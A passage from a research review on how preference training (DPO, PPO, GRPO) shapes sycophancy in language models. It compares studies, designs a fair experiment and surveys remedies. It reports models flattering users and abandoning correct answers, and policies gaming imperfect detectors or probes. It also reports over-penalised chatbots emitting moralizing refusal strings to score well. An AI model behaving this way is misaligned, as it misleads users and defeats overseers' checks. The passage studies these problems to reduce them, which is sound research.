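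Treating SFT as separate from preference training is also a problem, because other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. A small model can therefore learn sycophancy in SFT that a larger model acquired from training with a reward model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence, because the larger models' developers have not published detailed training recipes. Their results show when the three small models became sycophantic but do not rule out the larger models' preference training as the original cause.

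### How much a model yields, and on which questions

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found similar timing in a much larger set of 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the path from a base model to one released model. Of these, 504 came from pretraining, which the three-pipeline study covered at only a few points.

Checkpoints differ in what they know, so Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves. In one trial, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and the prewritten answer calls this wrong. The user then says they are fairly confident it was acceptable, and the model gives a second verdict. The measure of yielding is

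probability of changing the verdict after the objection − probability of changing it after a neutral remark

The subtraction matters because weak models change their answers even after a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B did so 46 percent of the time. The researchers also ran every question with the opposite first answer, so some changes correct a mistake. The measure therefore shows how much a user's words affect the model's answers, which is broader than sycophancy.

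In most lineages, models yielded to users before any SFT or preference training, but the behaviour appeared at different times:

- In OLMo 3 7B, yielding to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, for which the developers had added examples of instructions.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint and showed no clear trend over the next 52.
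- Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27. The finished model scored 0.30.

Post-training as a whole changed the amount of sycophancy by a median of 0.11, raising it in some lineages and lowering it in others. The direction can also depend on the subject. OLMo 3 7B Instruct yielded less than its base model on moral questions but more on factual claims, where its score rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

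Later training has a greater effect on which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai measured this by testing how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding predicts the finished model's, after allowing for verdicts that change without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's own pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the finished model's pattern perfectly.

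| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| After SFT | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| After DPO | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In OLMo 3 Think, a version trained to reason at length, most of the pattern formed during SFT, and DPO added little. DPO accounted for much more of the pattern in the Instruct version. In OLMo 2 32B, which belongs to another lineage, most of it formed during RLVR.

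Models trained from the same base can be sycophantic on different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's chat model both started from Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut question, the user's opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised that of Meta's model only from 0.49 to 0.60. A DPO model and an RLHF model could therefore have the same average sycophancy and still mislead different users.

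These results show at which stage changes occur, but not why. Data, training objective and length of training all change between stages, so the rise in Instruct's score after DPO could come from the preference pairs, the DPO loss or both. The tests also restrict the model to two possible verdicts, and each set has only 240 questions.

### Why one test doubled and another barely moved

OLMo 3's DPO stage raised its SycEval score from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Blank and colleagues measured a rise from about 12 to 32 percent over the same stage. Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from what the user says, because Blank and colleagues' figures cover only objections that name no answer, while every rebuttal in SycEval names a particular wrong answer.

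| Objection to OLMo 3 7B's correct answer | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Names no answer, general knowledge | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Names a wrong option, general knowledge | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Names a wrong answer, maths (SycEval) | 46.9% | 53.5% |
| Names a wrong answer, medicine (SycEval) | 86.7% | 82.2% |

After SFT, the model already gave in often when the user named a wrong answer, and DPO changed this rate by less than 7 points in either direction. When the user named no answer, the SFT model usually kept its own, and DPO made it less likely to do so. The two studies therefore agree much more closely than their headline figures suggest. Neither study made this comparison, but repeating SycEval without the suggested answers would test it directly.

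The starting level explains only part of the contrast. The increase from 12.5 to 31.6 percent multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.2, and the same multiplication would have raised SycEval's rate from 60.5 to 83 percent. The rate for medical answers fell instead, so DPO cannot have had a uniform effect that only looked smaller on SycEval because its starting rate was higher.

The tests also differ in their questions and in what they count as sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used the same questions for every model, whereas SycEval scores each checkpoint only on the questions it answered correctly, so the set changes from stage to stage. SycEval also presents half of its rebuttals before the model has answered, as a note attached to the question. A model that accepts such a note has followed a bad hint rather than abandoned an answer it gave in the same conversation.

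Answer formats and judges differ too. Blank and colleagues asked for a single letter and used a fixed rule to read it. SycEval allows long answers, and GPT-5.4 mini compares them with a reference. This comparison is straightforward when the answer is a number, as in maths, but harder for medical advice, which can be partly right. The overall score also depends on how much weight each subject gets. If maths and medicine had equal weight, OLMo 3's increase would be about 1 point instead of 3.3.

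Tülu 3's DPO stage lowered the rate of giving in on both of Blank and colleagues' measures, and it lowered SycEval scores in maths and medicine. This agreement across all four measures would be less likely if the two groups' methods were simply incompatible.

Huang and Cai describe an anonymous manuscript, *Locating sycophancy across training stages in open language models* (2026), which reports that base models rarely give up their own correct answer after a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", but that models do give it up after later training. The evidence that sycophancy begins before preference training is therefore stronger for deference to a stated view than for giving in to a bare challenge.

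### What the choice of method could still change

None of the preference stages in the three-pipeline study used a reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used anchored preference optimization (APO), which also trains directly on pairs. These stages added little sycophancy on average, but that doesn't show that RLHF would have added little. PPO with a reward model that favours agreement might have raised the scores much more, and a good reward model might have lowered them. Huang and Cai cannot settle this either, because where they could compare models before and after preference training, that training was mostly DPO.

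The closest stage-by-stage evidence on a reward model's effect is still the study of Claude 2, in which two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's RLVR stage, which used a language model's scores as rewards for some prompts, offers weaker evidence. During that stage, the model became much more likely to agree with users' opinions, but the rate at which it gave in to unexplained objections barely changed. The stage also rewarded checkable answers, so it is unclear which reward caused the rise in agreement.

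A high sycophancy score after SFT also doesn't limit how much sycophancy preference training can remove. Under the ideal formula that DPO and RLHF share, training multiplies the reference model's odds of agreeing by a factor that depends on the judges' preferences and β. If SFT left the camper's chatbot agreeing 60 percent of the time and only 40 percent of judges preferred agreement, either method would reduce the rate to 50 percent at β = 1 and to 2.5 percent at β = 0.1.

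## Comparing DPO and reward-model training fairly

No published experiment settles whether DPO or training against a reward model produces the less sycophantic chatbot. A fair test would start both methods from the same SFT model, train them on the same preference pairs, and measure how sycophantic the resulting models are. Only one experiment, posted on a personal website, appears to have done all of this. It covered a single model and found less sycophancy with a reward model than with DPO. Larger studies controlled the model and the data but measured other behaviour.

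### The one direct comparison

*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, part of a series of posts on removing sycophancy, describes the experiment. The author first used SFT to make Qwen3-8B, an open model, more sycophantic. The next step was to train that model on 3,074 pairs in which the honest response was always the chosen one. DPO, IPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) learned from the pairs directly. For GRPO, the author trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to score eight new responses to each prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model then judged the answers of every version:

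| Measure | Original model | After sycophantic SFT | DPO | SimPO | IPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 25.9% | 60.0% | 26.4% | 10.4% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Sycophantic answers to factual questions | 39.3% | 60.4% | 44.7% | 27.5% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Sycophantic feedback | 11.5% | 19.6% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Overall sycophancy | 25.6% | 46.7% | 26.8% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 16.9% |
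| Correct answers without pressure | 61.6% | 48.5% | 57.7% | 55.8% | not given | 53.1% |

GRPO's overall rate was almost 10 points below DPO's, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument for dropping the reward model were right. But SimPO, which also uses no reward model, came within a point of GRPO and may have done better. Its published overall rate is 17.6 percent, but its first three rows average 14.6 percent. For every other version, the overall rate equals the average of those rows, so at least one of SimPO's published figures is probably wrong.

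The ranking also depends on the test. GRPO gave up correct answers much less often than DPO, but its feedback on poems was sycophantic more often (32.5 percent versus 23.8 percent). GRPO also hedged in 18.4 percent of its answers, more than any other version, so part of its low score on the first test may come from vaguer answers rather than better corrections.

The methods did not get equal treatment either. GRPO had a weaker penalty for drift than DPO (β = 0.04 against 0.1), and its figures come from the best of four runs. In another of those runs, the author reduced the reward model's scores to +1 or −1, and the overall rate was 31.2 percent, worse than DPO's. Two ways of using the same reward model therefore differed by 14 points, more than GRPO and DPO did. SimPO needed similar tuning. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, an earlier post in the series, reports that SimPO learned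 nothing at the learning rate its inventors recommend.

Even with equal tuning, these pairs would be a weak test of the original claim. Their labels always favoured honesty, and the reward model ranked 95.7 percent of held-out pairs correctly, so it had few errors for the policy to exploit. The experiment shows that a reward model can help remove sycophancy when the data clearly penalize it. Advocates of DPO worry instead that ordinary preference data can produce a reward model that slightly overrates agreement.

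Two other experiments come close to a fair test. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) compared GRPO with three earlier remedies on SmolLM3-3B, using the same data splits and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. However, none of the three was DPO, and GRPO's reward did not come from a model trained on preference pairs. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared DPO with GRPO using a learned reward model, and both methods used the same preference pairs and SFT starting point. But they measured deception rather than sycophancy, and the results of the comparison depended on the labelling and the drift penalty.

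### Shared data, but a test of truthfulness

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison on shared data. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. On each dataset, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs, and the model being trained generated new responses to prompts from the same dataset.

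Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It led by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics and 1.2 percent in general domains. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 percent.

The closest of these benchmarks to sycophancy is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The SFT model scored 56.6 on it, and the trained models scored as follows:

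| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.2 | 54.2 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 58.5 | 55.8 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 68.1 | 60.1 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 71.5 | +2.2 |

DPO beat PPO on four of the five datasets, and its average lead across all five was 2.5 points. Nectar accounts for most of that lead, and without it the average falls to 1.1 points, which weakens the case for dropping the reward model. PPO did better on UltraFeedback, where both methods got their best scores. DPO's score varied by 13 points across datasets, so the choice of data again mattered more than the choice of method.

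TruthfulQA also measures whether a model answers truthfully when the user hasn't taken a side, which is different from resisting sycophancy. A model could answer a neutral question about boiling water at altitude correctly and still agree with the camper who has it backwards. Similarly, OLMo 3's accuracy rose slightly in the same DPO stage that more than doubled how often it gave in. A model can also do badly on TruthfulQA without being sycophantic, by repeating a popular myth that the user never endorsed.

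Other studies of truthfulness have the same limitation, and some do not separate the methods. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that truthfulness fell by 25 percent after preference training, but that figure is an average over several models and over both PPO and DPO.

Ivison and colleagues also show why researchers need to test the finished chatbot, not just its reward model. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mix of data, its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the chatbot trained against it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A reward model that looks less sycophantic on a test could likewise fail to produce a less sycophantic chatbot.

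### Why released models can't settle the question

It would be quicker to take chatbots that developers have already released and compare those trained with DPO with those trained by RLHF. The difference between the two groups could then have many causes besides the reward model:

- The preference data may differ, as the audits of Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment showed.
- Different teacher models may have written the responses, which was enough to raise or lower OLMo 3's sycophancy under DPO.
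- The starting models may differ. Starling-LM was already flattering before its RLHF stage, which a comparison of finished models would not show.
- One model may have moved further from its reference model. The formulas in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predict larger changes under stronger optimization even when the reward is identical.
- A "DPO model" may have learned partly from its own responses. Yang and colleagues list the datasets in Tülu 3's DPO stage, and several carry the label "on-policy", which means that the model being trained supplied some of the responses.
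- Developers may have added later stages, such as the RLVR stage in which OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most.

RLHF models also differ from one another. Besides Claude 2, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested an earlier 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained against a different reward model. The earlier assistant's feedback and factual answers became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning, while its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. In Claude 2, that tendency increased, but sycophancy in factual answers did not. A researcher's conclusion about RLHF would therefore depend on which of these models they picked to represent it.

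### An experiment that separates the causes

Comparing ordinary DPO with PPO does not isolate the effect of the reward model, even when the data and starting model match. PPO also uses a different algorithm and trains on fresh responses generated by the changing policy. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) cites findings that methods collecting new responses during training consistently outperform methods that use a fixed dataset. If PPO produced a more or less sycophantic model than DPO, the fresh responses could be the reason.

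Researchers can separate these effects with online DPO, a version of iterative DPO that collects new pairs at every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO does not depend on how the responses were generated, so it can train on the policy's own responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a reward model scores several responses to each prompt and the highest- and lowest-scoring become the new pair. A fair experiment also needs a version without the reward model, in which the judge who labelled the original pairs also labels the new ones.

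The experiment then has five versions, all trained from the same SFT model:

| Version | Responses | Who labels or scores them | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen | Fixed | The judge | Imitates the chosen response |
| DPO | Fixed | The judge | DPO loss |
| Online DPO, judge | Fresh | The judge | DPO loss |
| Online DPO, reward model | Fresh | A reward model trained on the fixed pairs | DPO loss |
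| PPO | Fresh | The same reward model | PPO |

Each version differs from the one above it in a single column. Comparing SFT with DPO shows what the rejected responses contribute. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) includes this SFT control, using the same examples and training settings as its DPO runs. Comparing DPO with judge-labelled online DPO isolates the effect of fresh sampling. Replacing the judge with the reward model then isolates the effect of the reward model, and the final change to PPO isolates the effect of its algorithm.

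Suppose the versions agreed with users' false claims at these hypothetical rates: 35 percent for DPO, 28 percent for online DPO with the judge, 33 percent for online DPO with the reward model, and 34 percent for PPO. DPO and PPO would look almost the same, even though fresh sampling would have lowered the rate by 7 points, the reward model would have raised it by 5, and PPO's algorithm would have added 1. Given these rates, a developer should prefer online DPO with the judge to either standard method, but a comparison of only DPO and PPO would not have tested it.

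The SFT model should write both responses in every original pair, so that differences between teachers can't explain the result and fresh sampling changes only whether the responses come from the current policy. An AI judge with fixed instructions is more practical than human labelers, who would have to label new pairs throughout training, but a smaller run with human labels should follow. All versions should use the same prompts. Zeng and colleagues describe a standard RLHF pipeline that uses a separate prompt set for reinforcement learning, which would train PPO on prompts that DPO never saw.

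The prompts should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* balanced its pairs this way so that the model would not learn to always disagree. The shuffled-label control from that experiment should also be run once for each method.

The dataset also has to be large. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's SFT model needed at least 75,000 strong-against-weak pairs to become as sycophantic as the released DPO model. An experiment with 3,000 ordinary pairs might find no difference between the methods because neither model had learned the bias yet.

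### Matching how far the models move

Setting the same β for every version would not make them drift equally, because DPO and PPO compute the penalty on different responses and the learning rate also affects how far a model moves. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the first GRPO run used one-twentieth of the best run's learning rate. The resulting model's KL divergence from the reference model reached only 0.018, and its sycophancy did not change.

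Researchers should directly measure how far each policy drifts from the reference model. At each saved checkpoint, the policy answers the same held-out prompts, and the average of log(π/π_ref) over its responses estimates the KL divergence. Training each version with several values of β gives a curve of sycophancy against drift, so researchers can compare the versions at equal drift. Every version should get the same number of tuning runs. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance and apply it to questions that are not in the final test.

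Some methods drift further than others to achieve the same improvement, so a second comparison should match the versions on the quality of their ordinary answers instead of on drift. If the DPO version is less sycophantic at equal drift but also less helpful, it may only have learned less from the data.

Comparisons should report average answer length next to each result. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training a model with GRPO to resist sycophancy. In the first version, the reward rose, then training collapsed as the KL divergence climbed and the answers became extremely short. Imposing a minimum length stabilized training. Extremely short answers leave little room for flattery, so a collapsed run could look like a success on a sycophancy test.

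### What to measure, and on how many questions

The final test should report three rates:

- False agreement, when the model goes along with a claim that it should correct.
- Warranted agreement, when it confirms a claim that is true or changes its answer after good evidence.
- Over-correction, when it disputes a claim that is true.

The rates of warranted agreement and over-correction cannot replace each other, because an evasive answer to a user who is right lowers warranted agreement but does not count as over-correction. Either rate would reveal a model that contradicts everyone.

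Bhattacharjee and colleagues' SycoDrift test could supply many of the false claims. It has 3,298 single messages from invented users, spread evenly over five subjects, seven kinds of pressure, and different levels of stakes and openness to criticism. The messages are fixed, so every model answers the same ones. The kinds of pressure are less distinct than intended, since two independent AI judges agreed that the intended tactic was the dominant one in only 23.3 percent of a sample. SycoDrift's claims are invalid, contested or unverifiable, so researchers would need to add plainly true claims to measure over-correction.

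Models should write full answers in this test. During GRPO training on Qwen3-8B, the author measured sycophancy from the probabilities the model gave to particular answers, and a user's wrong suggestion still raised it by about 26 points. When the model wrote full answers and the judge graded them, the difference was 2.7 points. The author reports no such discrepancy between the two measures for DPO and SimPO, so using probabilities would have biased the comparison against GRPO, the method with a reward model.

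The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose one method produces false agreement 30 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. The usual formula for the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates,

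n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

A difference of 2 points, 30 against 32 percent, would take about 8,400 questions per model.

These must be independent questions. Asking 137 questions with ten different objections each also produces 1,370 answers, but a model that changes its answer after one objection will often change it after another objection on the same question. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 1,370 answers carry about as much information as 250 independent ones.

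Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the models behave differently on only 15 percent of the questions, with the first model alone giving in on 5 percent and the second alone on 10 percent. The difference is still 5 points, but a test that compares the models question by question needs only about 470 questions. Researchers don't know before the experiment how often the models will differ, so planning for 1,370 questions is safer.

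Using more questions does not reduce chance differences between training runs. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the data, can produce different rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points from this source alone, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard error to 1.9 points.

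### Which results would support or refute the claim

If DPO had a clearly lower rate of false agreement than PPO at equal drift and quality, without less warranted agreement or more over-correction, that would strongly support the claim that removing the reward model reduces sycophancy. But the reward model would be the likely cause only if online DPO also became more sycophantic when the reward model replaced the judge. Otherwise, DPO's fixed responses or its loss would explain the difference.

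The researchers should repeat the experiment with reward models of different sizes, because a single bad reward model can make any alternative look good. They should also use at least two sets of labels, one that favours agreement with false claims and one that favours correction. If DPO produces the less sycophantic model with the first set but the more sycophantic one with the second, it may be learning all preferences more weakly.

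The claim would fail as a general rule if PPO reliably matched or beat DPO under these conditions with a reward model of the kind developers ordinarily use. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to establish a match. If both methods scored 30 percent on 300 separate questions each, the 95 percent confidence interval would allow a difference of about 7 points in either direction. With 1,370 questions each, the margin would shrink to about 3.4 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. Only the larger sample would let a developer conclude that removing the reward model offers no advantage as large as 5 points.

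## Reducing sycophancy with either method

Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the preference pairs, the reward, the loss, or what the model learns from the loss. Only changing the reward normally requires a reward model. Better pairs or a penalty on agreement can work when the pairs openly favour agreement, but they do little when the pairs contain almost no visible sycophancy, as in OLMo 3. The most successful remedy there so far has been a penalty on the model's internal activity during DPO.

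### Changing the data

An early remedy changed the SFT data. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman describe work by Wei and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM model on survey questions about language research. Each question came with a correct answer that did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy on such questions fell by an average of 20 percent, but this did not extend to questions about politics or philosophy.

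Preference pairs also show the model which answer to avoid. The simplest change is the rebalancing by claim validity described earlier. It needs few resources and no reward model, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test it by training a model.

Developers can also choose teacher models that give in to users equally often, so that DPO has no difference to amplify. Matching the measured rates may not be enough, because Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy could still rise when both teachers gave in about equally often. Having one model write both responses is safer.

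Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, did this for personal advice. Their method, PlurPO, builds pairs that favour criticism of the user when the user's actions would harm others:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists the people affected. If a busy researcher asks whether to let an AI write their conference reviews, the list might include the authors of the papers and the researcher's partner.
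2. The model in training writes ten responses. Some answer the user directly, while others take the viewpoint of someone on the list.
3. The frozen copy decides whether each response endorses or criticizes the user, and whether each person, including the user, would accept that.
4. A response that everyone accepts becomes the chosen one, and a response that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected one.

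The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO, and the cycle repeats. The variant adds a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response probable, which counters the likelihood displacement described earlier. It worked better than plain DPO in this setting. The researchers tested PlurPO on models from four families and report these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
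| General advice: gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Stated intentions to cause harm: model endorses them | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Conflicts in which Reddit readers blamed the user: model clears the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side: model clears both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The ideal score in every row is zero. The first row can also show over-correction, because a model that criticized everyone would endorse users less often than people do.

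The endorsement rates in the first two rows count only explicit endorsements and explicit criticism, so a model can lower them by making its endorsements vaguer. Suppose 34 of 100 answers explicitly endorse a harmful plan and 66 explicitly criticize it. If training made 30 of those endorsements implicit, the rate would fall from 34 to 6 percent (4 of the 70 answers still counted), with no increase in criticism.

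PlurPO needs no reward model, but it uses a frozen copy of the model as a judge, and that copy's biases can enter the labels. Writing and judging ten responses per prompt also takes computation. Developers may be able to reuse the pairs across models, since pairs made for an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of prompt, so their results do not show that training on pairs about personal conflicts would stop a model from giving up correct answers.

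Some of the trained models began to answer as if they were one of the affected people, describing their own hurt feelings, and needed an extra round of training to stop. This probably happened because responses written from those people's viewpoints were chosen more often. Different instructions can therefore leave the same kind of clue as different teachers, even when one model writes all the responses.

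When training on such pairs reduces sycophancy, the reduction is due to the pairs, not to removing the reward model. In the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, pairs that always favoured honesty greatly reduced sycophancy both with DPO and with a reward model.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

A developer who cannot replace biased pairs can correct the reward model's scores instead. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy π* among those that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference model does.

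That policy results from subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

As before, A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. A fixed amount is enough because the constraint depends only on how often the policy agrees. The closest policy to π* that meets the constraint therefore keeps the relative probabilities within the agreeing answers and within the corrections, and moves probability only between the two groups.

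The formula for π* gives the size of λ. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by e^{−λ/β}, so the trained policy's odds of agreeing become

[ p/(1 − p) ] · (m₁/m₀) · e^{−λ/β}

where p is the reference model's agreement rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{r/β} over its agreeing and correcting responses. These odds equal the starting odds, p/(1 − p), when

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

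If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already lowers agreement and no penalty is necessary.

For the camper, a 60 percent preference for agreement gives m₁/m₀ = e^{0.405/β}, so the penalty λ is 0.405 at any β. This penalty cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to its starting 30 percent, from 39 percent at β = 1 or 96 percent at β = 0.1. Cutting agreement to 5 percent at β = 0.1 would take a larger penalty, about 0.62.

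When agreeing answers differ in reward, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example, corrections score 1 and agreeing answers score 0, except for the one in ten that is persuasive enough to score 5. No penalty is needed at β = 10, but λ must be 1.76 at β = 1 and 3.77 at β = 0.1. The penalty controls only how often the model agrees. At β = 1 it restores the 30 percent rate, but persuasive answers then make up 94 percent of the agreeing answers, compared with 10 percent before training.

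Calculating λ separately for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false claims. This penalty guarantees only that average agreement does not rise. Suppose judges prefer agreement 60 percent of the time on half of the claims and 75 percent on the other half. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that agrees 30 percent of the time on every claim, a shared penalty of about 0.97 keeps the average at 30 percent. But the policy then agrees with almost none of the claims in the first half and 60 percent of those in the second.

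### Can the policy fool the agreement detector?

The penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement, which could be another language model or a small classifier. Training must apply the penalty only where the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit or conveyed through selective framing, and that a model optimized against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes.

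The penalty can fail even if the detector misses only a small share of sycophantic answers. Suppose it misses one in ten of the answers that agree with the camper, perhaps those that shorten the cooking time without mentioning the physics. With a penalty of 0.405 at β = 0.1, the policy shifts towards these undetected answers and agrees 74 percent of the time, while the detector flags only 10 percent of all answers. At β = 1, true agreement would be 31 percent, so the damage depends heavily on how strongly the developer optimizes.

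Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one. They trained a linear probe, a one-layer classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ · sycophancy score

They chose λ so that the penalty varied, on average, three-quarters as much as the original reward across 32 responses to the same request. The test used 300 poems. OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments for each request, and the reward model UltraRM selected the best. With more comments to choose from, the feedback selected by the original reward became more sycophantic, while the feedback selected by the corrected reward became less so.

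This supports penalizing sycophancy in the reward, but it does not test the formula for λ. The poems contained no false claims, and the probe gave each comment a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no result. Choosing among 32 comments also gives a model little opportunity to find comments that the probe scores wrongly. The method requires labelled examples and access to the reward model's internal activity, and Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

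Longer training can make a probe unreliable, as Fel and colleagues at Goodfire found with one that detects harmful content. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When training could directly change the internal activity that the probe used, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A newly fitted probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the model still contained the information, but the original probe could no longer detect it reliably.

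Computing the penalty from a frozen copy of the starting model largely preserved the original probe. But after hundreds of updates, the chatbots answered harmful requests with moralizing monologues or strings of refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. A penalty on agreement could similarly reward evasion or needless contradiction, so developers need to read the trained model's answers as well as track its scores.

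### Adding the penalty to DPO's loss

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, but the same correction can enter its loss. Suppose the labels follow the reward r, and the developer wants the policy that would be optimal for r − λA. Up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, that policy's implicit reward r̂ equals r − λA, so r equals r̂ + λA. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

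−log σ( r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r) + λ · [ A(x, y_c) − A(x, y_r) ] )

This derivation is untested. If the chosen response agrees with a false belief and the rejected one corrects it, the added margin is +λ. The margin then accounts for part of the judge's preference, so the loss pushes the policy less towards agreement. If the chosen response is the correction, the margin is −λ and the loss pushes the policy more towards correction. If both responses agree with the belief or both correct it, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

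In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 labels favour agreement and 40 favour correction. With λ = 0.405, each label for agreement starts with a weight of 0.4 and each label for correction with 0.6. The pushes towards agreement (60 × 0.4) and correction (40 × 0.6) both equal 24 from the start, so the policy keeps agreeing 30 percent of the time.

The margin gives less protection when each pair has a single label, because the loss then has no finite optimum for any value of λ. With an explicit reward model, the developer can measure the gap the model learned and subtract it, but with DPO the developer has to choose λ before training and stop early enough for λ to have an effect.

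In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give a DPO loss of the same form but replace A with a learned score for an unwanted trait. They call subtracting this score "reward shaping" and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with OLMo 3's training data. In one experiment, they rewrote 5 percent of the data to teach traits such as conflict avoidance and overconfidence, and reward shaping substantially reduced how strongly the model learned those traits.

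It had much less effect on the sycophancy already in the data. The SFT model already scored high on a set of sycophancy tests. DPO changed that score only slightly, and reward shaping returned it roughly to the SFT level. A stronger correction lowered general accuracy without further reducing sycophancy. On physics questions, where Bhalla and colleagues had found pairs that encouraged flattery, their best intervention lowered average praise, but the change was not statistically significant.

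They suggest that the method needs a clear signal to remove, and that the pairs contained too few clearly sycophantic responses. Their score also wasn't a label for agreement with a false belief, so these experiments test the general idea more than the exact loss above.

### When the pairs contain nothing to remove

This difficulty is clearest in OLMo 3's strong-against-weak pairs. Fel and colleagues confirmed that the data contain almost no visible sycophancy and that removing the pairs a probe ranked as most sycophantic barely helps.

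They also tried reward shaping and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before release. The aim is for the model to learn to link the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting all acted much like a lower learning rate. They reduced sycophancy only to the extent that they made the model learn less from DPO overall.

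A method they call reliance shaping worked much better. It keeps the pairs and labels unchanged but discourages the model from using its internal representation of sycophancy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The researchers first took 4,706 conversations in which a user challenged the SFT model's correct answer. The model gave in during 2,217 of them and kept its answer in the rest. They then took the model's average internal activity when it gave in and subtracted the average when it kept its answer, which gave a direction, v, associated with giving in.

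During DPO, they estimated how much v contributes to the preference margin, the difference that the loss tries to widen between the chosen and rejected responses:

contribution = (slope of the margin along v) × (activity along v)

The slope measures how much the margin would change if the model's activity moved slightly along v. The training loss then becomes

DPO loss + λ · average of contribution²

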